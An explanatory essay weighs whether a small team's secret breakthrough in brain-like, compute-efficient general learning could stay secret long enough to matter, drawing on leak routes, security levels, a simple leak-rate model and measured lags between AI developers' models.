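# Whether a secret lead in efficient general learning could last long enough to matter

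## What is the question, and what would make a lead matter?

Efficient general learning is the ability to pick up any skill a human can, using little data and little computing power. People have this ability, but machines so far lack it. Companies train today's best-known AI systems, large language models, on enormous quantities of text in data centres full of specialised chips. Some researchers think a different learning algorithm, closer to whatever the brain does, would reach general intelligence on hardware that fits under a desk. If they are right, the decisive discovery could be an idea small enough for a few people to keep secret. The question is whether those few people could keep it secret long enough for their lead to change who holds power or how safely the technology arrives.

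### A learning algorithm like the brain's

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in detail that such an algorithm exists and has yet to be found. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues to future machines, starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. He thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about a hundred million similar units, which start with random settings and learn everything from there. Nobody knows how the units work. There are dozens of theories, but a correct and complete one would let someone write a simulation that does what the cortex does, including founding companies, and existing simulations fall far short of that.

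A reader who doubts that account of the cortex can consider the whole brain instead. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with that same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. So there must be some fairly compact recipe for learning in general, which Byrnes calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He gives the example of a person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, who improves rapidly within a few hours without needing a research project first. A machine with the same kind of algorithm would learn robotics or industrial design the same way, without engineers (or other AIs) assembling training data for each new job.

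Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train the system from scratch as well as to run it. Training would then take about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading language models in 2022. He explains his reasoning in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), published in 2023. Between 10 and 100 trillion signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Byrnes allows one arithmetic operation per signal, which gives an upper bound of 100 trillion operations a second. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card already on sale when he wrote, manages about 83 trillion. He gave a 75% chance that one PC with that card could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was then some three thousand times higher than his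 upper bound, though it was for a system that had to meet a lower standard.

Training adds less to the total computation than one might expect. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For language models, he cites the researcher Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the same ratio is several hundred million. Byrnes admits that he has no great explanation for the difference.

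Byrnes's upper bound for the brain's algorithm is 100 trillion operations a second. Twenty years at that rate comes to about 6 × 10²² operations, which would take 24 years on an RTX 4090 at full speed. Yet he expects training to take many months on one card, or a couple of weeks on the ten or so data-centre chips he thinks researchers would actually use. His estimate can be right only if the algorithm needs far less computation than his upper bound or a machine can skip most of a human childhood. He thinks both kinds of saving are possible. Even if his estimate were ten times too low, a start-up could still pay for the training run, so the strategic picture would hardly change.

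A more important caveat for anyone hoping to exploit a secret is that the 75% figure describes the hardware needed about three years after people have widely learned how to build such a system, once they have had time to make it efficient. Byrnes notes that the wait would be proportionally longer if only a few people knew the secret. A small, secretive team would therefore spend the early part of its lead with an inefficient version. His main worry about his own estimate is that researchers might miss some principle by which the brain saves computation and make up for it with brute force. That would also require more hardware, so the discovery would favour whoever already owned a data centre.

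In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that going from the stage where the new approach looks irrelevant to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research and development. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same transition takes millions of person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest Byrnes expects the transition to take.

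He reaches such a low figure by comparing brain-like systems with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, so most of the work comes before it can do anything impressive. Once a system can reach human level, it can surpass it with more training and little new research.

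This is the weakest step in the argument. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied beneath the essay that an approach with a simple core can still be slow to develop, as modern language models were, even though a 30-page guide could convey their core. He expects the first versions of any new approach to be weak and inefficient and to run on very large clusters. He also expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more chips would have a system that automates big parts of AI research.

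Byrnes answers in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that once people settled on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they improved the core learning algorithm by perhaps ten times between 2018 and 2026, and that much of the remaining progress came from better data and from fitting the software to particular hardware. If so, people who know what they are trying to build quickly get close to the best version of it. But Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. Greenblatt's sequence, in which crude versions come first and big computing clusters are used to get the most out of them, seems at least as likely.

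### A minority view

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. Most researchers expect progress to continue from these models, but Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence.

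The models have improved a lot since then. As of December 2026, the best of them, working as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the leading laboratories' code. AI has also solved mathematics problems that had been open for decades.

Results like these fit poorly with Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain research tools comparable to search engines and programming libraries. If language models can find proofs that mathematicians failed to find for decades, they may also find the learning algorithm, and several companies have models of similar strength.

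Someone can hold the majority view and still take a new approach seriously. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, thinks that extrapolating from language models gives the best forecast of AI progress. He also applies the rule of thumb that the wait for the next advance will probably be about as long as the time since the last one. The Transformer is nine years old, so this rule gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years", and that nobody knows. Investors have begun to fund the search. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn announced that the venture firm Sequoia was backing a start-up that aims to build models that learn from much less data.

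### Lead and required lead

A discoverer would have an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. This is separate from a trained model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Someone who learns the insight can use it to train new systems, whereas stolen weights are a copy of one finished system.

The secrecy period runs from the discovery until a rival holds the same insight, whether by leak, theft, inference or its own discovery. After that the rival still has to build something. Its catch-up time is how long it needs, with the insight in hand, to produce a comparable system. The lead is the sum of the two, in calendar time:

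lead = secrecy period + catch-up time

The required lead is the time the holder needs to achieve a stated aim. It starts at the discovery, so it includes the time the holder takes to build its own system. A secret matters for a given aim if the lead is longer than the required lead.

Suppose a rival learns the algorithm five months after its discovery and needs three more months to build a comparable system. The holder then has an eight-month lead. That is enough if it needs two months to build its own system and wants four months to test it before anyone else has one, since this takes six months in total. A holder that wants to get so far ahead that no rival can ever catch up, and expects this to take twenty months from discovery, would need another year.

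The features that would let a small team make the discovery would also help rivals catch up quickly. If training takes a couple of weeks on ten chips, a rival with the insight can repeat it almost at once. Alexander points out that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, have now done this. If one of them chose to bet on a new approach, it could quickly provide all the computing power needed.

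A rival's slowest step may be deciding to commit to the new approach. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach, even while watching the leader closely. A company with billions of dollars committed to language models might well hesitate. But one convincing demonstration would end that hesitation, and on Byrnes's figures most of the lead would have to come from secrecy.

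### What a lead could be for

The most ambitious aim for the leading project is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He treats whether the project would use that advantage as a separate question. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that the standard changes over time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Being able to destroy a great deal is not enough, because domination may require safety from every rival's present and future attacks.

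A lead of less than a year can be enough for this. Bostrom imagines a project that takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with its nearest rival six months behind. After nine months, the system contributes more to its own improvement than all outside effort does, and the rest takes only three more months. The leader therefore finishes three months before the rival's system reaches that point. Whether a lead is long enough depends largely on the speed and shape of takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it.

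Whether a lead matters also depends on the size of the jump. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed a dissent to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group that keeps one to itself will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One commenter objected that the team need only overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments would more likely seize the assets of a suddenly dominant firm. Byrnes expects a jump on that scale, to the equivalent of a million sped-up von Neumanns. Someone who expects a smaller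 jump has little reason to think that a few months' secrecy would give anyone control of the world.

A lead can also give its holder time for safety work, such as testing and correcting its system, before competition forces it to move ahead. This does not require overpowering anyone, but the lead must last as long as the work takes, and rivals keep catching up while the holder does it.

A commercial edge is by far the easiest of these aims to reach, because almost any lead is enough. A firm earns something every month that it alone can sell a better product, and it keeps those earnings when competitors arrive. According to Christiano, small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it. But a firm can have a very profitable half-year without changing who governs or how carefully anyone builds the next system, so this aim has the least bearing on the question unless the profits buy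 the chips and staff for a bid at something larger. Byrnes doubts that the discoverer would bother with a product at all, since a project that needs so few chips has little need for early revenue.

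## How does a secret algorithm get out?

If most of the lead has to come from secrecy, it matters how the secret could get out. There are five main ways. Staff could talk about it or take it to their next job. Someone could steal it. Outsiders could work it out from how a product behaves. The holder could publish it, or enough of it for others to fill in the rest. Another team could discover it independently.

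### What makes an insight easy to lose

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy research institute RAND, examines how AI companies could lose their methods and how they could prevent it. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and the team held longer interviews with eight experts. The experts rated how feasible each route to an insight would be for five grades of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a leading state with $1 billion. The team identified 44 routes, 38 of them taken from RAND's earlier study of stolen model weights. The six new ones mostly concern what people say, what they leave in view and what they remember after they quit.

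Although such leaks are feasible, nobody in the study estimated how often they happen. Most participants were security specialists, and only one was listed under AI research.

How easily an insight gets out depends on how large and complicated it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept (code, slides, somebody's head) and whether outsiders can detect it. Its value to a thief also depends on how well it transfers to other systems and how long it stays useful.

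An insight's shelf life can end because something better replaces it or because somebody else finds it. Only the second ends the secrecy period. But a holder could keep efficient general learning secret for five years and still gain nothing if language models reached the same capabilities by brute force in the meantime. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years.

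They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism at the core of the Transformer, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Efficient general learning would probably be harder to defend, since it would be compact and work for any task. Its only advantage is that few people would have to know how it works, because a system that trains on ten chips doesn't need hundreds of engineers to run it.

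### The routes

The experts worried most about staff, and gave top priority to what spies call human intelligence. This includes bribery and planted recruits, but also an employee saying too much at a conference or to a friend at another company. Technical controls alone can't prevent that. The experts also thought that even the weakest grade of attacker could exploit former employees.

The law can only partly keep an algorithm secret. Non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can limit the disclosure of specific information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that they don't stop methods and unwritten expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs. Trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge and skill. A court might well rule that it does cover a new learning algorithm, but by then the researcher's new employer would have learned it.

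Theft of an algorithm is hard to prevent mainly because the thief needs to take so little data. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) compares one kilobyte of text, a couple of paragraphs that could hold a useful part of a month's best insights, with the roughly two terabytes of a frontier model's weights. A company can watch for a transfer as large as the weights, which are two billion times the size of the text.

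Dean estimated that about 1,000 people had broad access to a leading American company's insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He assumed that 0.5% of them, or five people, were passing information to a rival state, roughly the proportion of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. Even if the company cut access to 200 people, he thought at least one spy would probably remain. At the same rate, a team of 15 would have a 7% chance of including a spy, though the real chance is surely lower for a team that no intelligence service has heard of. These are a forecaster's assumptions, and nobody has a count of spies in AI companies to check them against.

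How much outsiders can infer from a product varies a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some training tricks leave no visible trace, whereas rivals easily noticed and copied the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a product picked up an unfamiliar trade in an afternoon, every competitor would learn that efficient general learning exists, though not how it works. That alone could hurt the holder, because many more people would start looking for the algorithm and spies would know whom to target. The holder can prevent this by selling nothing, which Byrnes thinks it would do anyway.

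Publication is the easiest route to close for the finished algorithm, but a team that discovers efficient general learning will probably have published some of the steps that led there before anyone knew they mattered. AI developers build on one another's papers all the time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, of which DeepSeek had developed five. Even five may overstate the company's share, since developers tend to cite their own work.

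Independent discovery is the only route that security cannot block, and its likelihood depends on how many others are searching for the algorithm and how close they are to finding it.

The routes also differ in who ends up with the secret. Publication gives it to everyone at once, while theft gives it to one rival. That rival has every reason to keep quiet, so the original holder may go on planning around a lead it has already lost.

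### What it costs to guard an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security, each meant to protect against one grade of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | What it asks of a research organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Ordinary computer security, with almost no burden on research |
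| 2 | One professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers, sensitive work shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million and several months, or a disloyal insider | Formal compartments, staff screening and monitoring, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with up to $10 million, a year and a state behind them | Isolated networks, remote work only from approved places, travel rules, reviews of what staff publish, duty to report relationships |
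| 5 | A thousand specialists with up to $1 billion, several years and a leading state behind them | Work only at approved secure sites, perhaps with living quarters, vetting to government standards, tight limits on travel |

Even the fifth level is only meant to produce a system that someone could plausibly claim would stop most such operations. The experts disagreed about whether the upper levels are worth it. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded, soundproofed rooms essential against a state, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the rooms justified their cost. Experts who wanted the restrictions that slow research and those who stressed the burden of these restrictions generally acknowledged each other's point.

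For someone trying to exploit a lead, much of the burden of strict security is lost time. Suppose it cuts the speed of the holder's research by a quarter. A plan that would have taken 12 months now takes 16, so the extra security has to extend the secrecy period by more than four months to help.

The fifth level can also take years to set up because it requires secure buildings and vetted staff. Dean allows about 12 months to move from level 3 to level 5 for model weights if governments make it a top priority, and expects protection for algorithmic insights to take longer. A team that starts setting up this protection on the day of its discovery would spend the most valuable part of its lead without it.

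The main principle at every level above the first is to divide up the knowledge so that no one person has all of it. This suits a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, where one group can know how to clean the data and another how to keep the chips busy. It's hard to see how it would work for a single compact algorithm, because anyone who knows enough to improve the algorithm knows all of it. The holder can still restrict access to the surrounding work, or give some staff a finished program to use without explaining it, but everyone in the core group will be able to give away the whole algorithm.

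### A compact idea and a long tail of tricks

How much this matters depends on whether AI progress comes from a few big ideas or many small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas had reduced the computation needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study had estimated that developers needed 22,000 times less computation to reach the same performance by the end of that period. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations, and compared the Transformer at several sizes with the LSTM, the older design it replaced.

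Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360 times. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for splitting computation between a larger model and more data contributed 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6. Because these factors multiply, they are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer makes up 72% of the gain and the two changes together 88%. Most of the other innovations gave gains of less than 1.5 times each.

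That looks like strong evidence for a few big ideas, but it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thousands of times fewer than the big models of 2023. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may have mattered more than anything except the Transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and public datasets from 2019 with those from 2025 and found that most of the improvement came from the data, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts data as part of software progress too, and calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", "probably a bit of a misnomer".

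So progress in language models seems to have come from one or two compact ideas, a lot of work on data, and many small engineering improvements. The data work and the engineering are much harder to steal than the ideas. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes a constant stream of small optimisations, each fitted to a particular set of chips and a particular size of model. He guesses that they might make a careless first version 20 times cheaper to run, and that a further threefold saving might still be available many months later. The savings are limited, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. When a company buys new chips, its engineers have to redo much of the work.

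Someone who steals one of these tricks gains perhaps a few per cent, and may gain nothing if their company uses different hardware. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives this as one reason, alongside deliberate secrecy, why some innovations might not spread through the industry. A compact idea needs to leak only once, but to copy the whole tail of tricks, a rival would have to copy the organisation that keeps producing them.

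Even the long tail gets out eventually, often because people publish it. Byrnes discusses nanochat, an open project that anyone can download. It matches the 2019 language model GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks, but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (6 times), better data (8 times), a better learning algorithm (5 times) and optimisation (2.5 times).

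Computing power has also protected the leading companies, because a competitor who knew everything the leader knew would still have needed comparable data centres. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared test scores with training computation for 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Differences between companies explained 14 to 18% of the variation across the whole sample, but at the frontier, computation accounted for 80 to 90% of performance.

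Company know-how mattered much more for small models. Some developers needed 61 times as much computation as others to get the same performance. But that estimate covers everything a company does differently, including its data and the larger models it uses as teachers, so a secretive group with few chips might not gain as much from a better algorithm alone. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varied 41-fold between models from the same developer, which makes a stable secret recipe seem unlikely.

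Byrnes expects efficient general learning to depend little on training data and to need few chips, which would remove most of these protections. The simplicity that would let a small team build it would also let a rival copy it from a short description, without a private dataset or a new data centre. The small team would still have its own long tail of optimisations. Those would help against another small team, but a frontier laboratory could easily afford to run a version that was 20 times less efficient.

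Rivals' disbelief might protect the secret for a while. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 7.9 times at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one, and they warn that a transformative idea can look modest in a small test. A rival who hears a rumour, tries the idea for a week and sees nothing special may drop it. This could well happen, because Byrnes expects a brain-like system to look unimpressive until late in its development. But once the rival has some reason to persist, a full-scale test takes only a few weeks on a few chips.

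### How long would the secret last?

One can put the routes together in a simple model. Give each route a yearly rate, meaning the number of times a year one would expect the secret to get out that way if it could get out repeatedly. If the routes are independent and the rates stay constant, the rates add up. Call the total λ. The chance that the secret survives for t years is then

e^(−λt)

and the mean secrecy period is 1/λ years.

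Nobody has measured these rates for AI. The ones below are made up to show how the sum works.

| Route | Ordinary security | Strict security |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who talk or leave | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Theft | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Inference from a product | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Publication | 0.1 | 0 |
| Independent discovery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total per year | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean secrecy period | 7 months | 17 months |
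| Chance of lasting a year | 18% | 50% |

The mean slightly overstates how long a typical secret lasts, because a few long-lived secrets raise it. With a total rate of 1.7, half of all secrets get out within five months.

Strict security cuts the combined rate of the four routes that the holder can influence from 1.2 to 0.2 a year, but the secret still has only an even chance of lasting a year. Closing those routes completely would raise the secret's mean lifetime to only 24 months, as long as independent discovery stays at 0.5 a year. If many teams are close to the same idea, the holder can spend heavily on security and gain very little time.

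Assuming independence makes the holder's position look better than it is. One rumour could prompt a rival to poach staff, a state to send spies and other researchers to work on the right problem, all in the same month. Constant rates are also unrealistic, because the danger probably rises as the team grows and the rest of the field catches up. But a secret that has already survived for a year is more likely to be well kept. Someone who at first thought total rates of 1.7 and 0.7 a year equally likely should by then give the lower one a probability of 73%.

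The rival then has to catch up, which takes 30 person-years of work at the top of Byrnes's range. Sixty engineers would need at least six months, since research never divides up perfectly and new people have to learn the subject first. Adding six months brings the mean lead to 13 months under ordinary security and 23 under strict security. A rival that steals the finished program instead of the idea could skip most of this work and go almost straight to training.

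But the holder has to do the same work. If that takes 15 people two years, they stay ahead of a rival with 60 engineers only if they keep the secret for the first 18 months. At the illustrative rates, the chance of that is 8% under ordinary security and 35% under strict security. If the work takes three person-years instead of 30, the small team needs about ten weeks and the rival under three, so the secret has to last only about eight weeks, and the chances rise to 77% and 90%. The amount of work left after the discovery therefore matters at least as much as security. A short development favours the small team because a larger rival has less time to benefit from its extra engineers.

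### Estimating leaks from the number of people

The physicist David Robert Grimes has tried to estimate one of these rates from history. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether something like a faked moon landing could stay hidden. He assumed that each person in on a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. With N people, the chance that the secret is out after t years is

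L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

For small groups this is nearly the same as the model above with a staff rate of N times p, but for very large groups the expression in the exponent limits the rate to one leak a year, however many people know.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. By his count, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme PRISM involved up to 30,000 people and stayed secret for about six years. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, involved up to 6,700 people and went on for 25 years after it became plainly unethical. Faulty forensic work at the FBI involved up to 500 people and lasted six years. The first two cases each give a p of about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gives about 245 in a million.

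If 1,000 people at a company know the algorithm, the chance of exposure within a year is 0.4% using the low figure and about 20% using the high one. For a team of 15, it is only 0.4% even using the high figure. Grimes calculated that, using the low figure, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. If these numbers applied to AI, a small team would hardly need to worry about leaks by staff.

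There are good reasons to distrust these figures. Grimes used the largest head counts he could, to be generous to conspirators, which biases p downward. His 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, and if only 300 people knew about the programme, p is a hundred times higher. He also used only secrets that got out, which biases p upward because it excludes the ones that were kept. His estimate leaves out discovery by outsiders as well.

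Shortly after publication, the reader nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the equation was wrong for groups whose size changes over time. For such groups, Grimes's curves showed a secret's chance of having already come out rising and then falling, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this, and his results for groups of constant size, the only ones used here, still stand. Another reader objected that three cases can't give a general value of p when one is more than 50 times the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that there had been no estimates before. Both have a point, but three cases with a 60-fold spread are a poor basis for planning.

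The larger problem is that whistleblowing differs from letting a trade secret slip. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed PRISM, had to decide that his employer was doing wrong, tell the world and accept the consequences. An engineer who explains a learning algorithm at a new job, probably a better-paid one, may not think of it as a leak. Only one company needs to hear the explanation, and the public may never find out. Rivals also have good reason to seek out people who might talk, whereas the doctors in the Tuskegee study had no competitors offering them higher salaries for their secret.

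All this suggests that p is higher for trade secrets, perhaps much higher. The illustrative staff rate of 0.6 a year, spread over 1,000 people, is 600 in a million, about two and a half times Grimes's highest estimate and 150 times his lowest. That is a guess, but it seems plausible for a company whose researchers change jobs often. A dozen people who own shares in the project and believe the algorithm would be dangerous in other hands might keep the secret far better. But if one of them came to think the group meant to seize power with it, that person would have much the same reason to talk as Snowden had.

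## How long have AI developers kept their methods to themselves?

Nobody records when a rival learns an AI company's method, so researchers use public release dates and test scores to work out how long others took to build something as good. These lags are the best evidence from within AI about how long methods stay secret, but they also include the time rivals spent finding chips, training models and deciding when to publish.

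### From GPT-3 to o1

The most closely studied case is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, covers nine such models. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, after seven months. After 23 months, in May 2022, Meta became the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3 and release an equally good model, OPT-175B, for others to download.

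OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper, so little about it was secret after publication, and the lag before rivals matched it was nearly all time they needed to catch up. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, names access to computing power as the main obstacle. Most of the early followers made small changes to methods they already knew. A rival copying an algorithm that trains on ten chips wouldn't be held back by computing power, so GPT-3 is a poor guide to how long that rival would need.

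DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020 but didn't publish it until December 2021. During that year, an outsider comparing published models would have thought DeepMind was still behind. Cottier estimated that the Gopher paper could have been ready nine months sooner, and that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner. Both developers seem to have delayed partly to keep powerful models from spreading before people understood the possible harms.

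OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and disclosed almost nothing about its design. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, covers most important models and can be used to measure how quickly rivals caught up. Anthropic was the first to pass GPT-4's original score, with Claude 3 Opus, after 11.5 months. Google, Meta and Mistral followed, and Alibaba became the fifth after 18 months.

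The next big step was o1, the first of the reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, but did not publish the details. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek put an early version of its own reasoning model online. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek released the full model, R1, with downloadable weights and a public paper explaining its training method.

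| Model | First rival to pass its score | Fifth rival to pass its score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Anthropic, 11.5 months | Alibaba, 18 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek, 4 months | Alibaba, 7.5 months |

These dates are approximate, because the scores have margins of error of several points. By Epoch's figures, R1 scored 139.7, below the 142.7 of the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released 34 days earlier. No Chinese model passed 142.7 until July 2025, seven months after o1's release. People who say that DeepSeek matched o1 within weeks are relying on a few prominent tests.

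A bigger problem is that release dates start the clock too late, because a company can work on an insight for a long time before selling anything based on it. The lag between two releases is related to the lead like this:

lag between releases = lead − holder's time from discovery to release + rival's delay before release

Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, which most accounts treat as the beginning of o1. If they are right, OpenAI had the insight at least ten months before the o1 preview, and its lead over DeepSeek would be about 14 months instead of four, minus any time that DeepSeek held R1 back. DeepSeek had a working version by November 2024, so the secrecy lasted at most about a year after the Reuters report.

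This suggests that a developer might keep its lead longer if it sold nothing. OpenAI seems to have kept its advantage for most of a year while the work was internal, and DeepSeek showed its own version within ten weeks of seeing the product. But this is one case, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows when its researchers started. The press had also been writing about Q* all year, so rivals had reason to start looking before OpenAI released the product.

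Lists of replications also have a selection effect. OpenAI's o1 is widely known because OpenAI sold it and others copied it. If a company has used a training method since 2022 that no rival has found, the method won't appear in any such list.

### The gaps in 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most visible followers. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day in that period, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model and counted back to the last date when the leading model hadn't been significantly better.

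The four-month estimate depends heavily on what Epoch meant by "significantly". Epoch treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the simulated datasets used to estimate the scores' uncertainty. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap was eight points, or almost seven months at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. So six or seven months seems a better estimate than four of how long open models take to draw level.

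Even that estimate may be too low. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. Results in particular skills are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, puts the lag at six to seven months on a cybersecurity index in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Britain's AI institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

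A model's measured lag can differ considerably depending on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used scores from the firm Artificial Analysis and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores more than four points below GPT-5.4, and the frontier passed its score in November 2025, almost seven months before GLM-5.2 came out.

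Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14, and the longest was the wait for a Chinese model better than GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so this is largely the same gap as the one between open and closed models.

Later scores fall within the same range. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, stayed ahead of every Chinese model until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it nine months later. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, scored close to the best American model available just before GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March. That put it a little over four months behind on the day of its release. The lag is shortest on release day and grows until the next Chinese model arrives.

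Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reported the figures behind this. R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by 2.7%. But for a question about leads, months matter more than percentages, and a small percentage gap can correspond to a lag of many months. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored less than 7% below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after it, but was only level with the American frontier of the previous autumn.

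The gaps among the big American companies are smaller still. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That three-point gap amounts to between two and three months.

### A five-point lead

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 174, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the previous high as GPT-6 Astra's 169. Five points at 14 points a year is a little over four months:

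5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named the two models joint leaders of the index.

OpenAI had been working on GPT-6.2 Astra for months and happened to release it at nearly the same time as Anthropic released its model, so it obviously didn't learn Anthropic's methods and train a new model in a week. The four-month figure is how long the field would take to gain five points at its usual pace, which has little to do with how long any one competitor will take. Someone who saw only the scores on 9 November could easily have concluded that Anthropic's lead would last until March.

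How many months a lead in points represents also depends on the pace of progress. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, about 11.5 points higher than Anthropic's best public model five months earlier, which is a rate of nearly 28 points a year. At that rate, a five-point lead amounts to only about two months. A developer that measures its lead against last year's rate of progress may therefore think it has twice as much time as it does.

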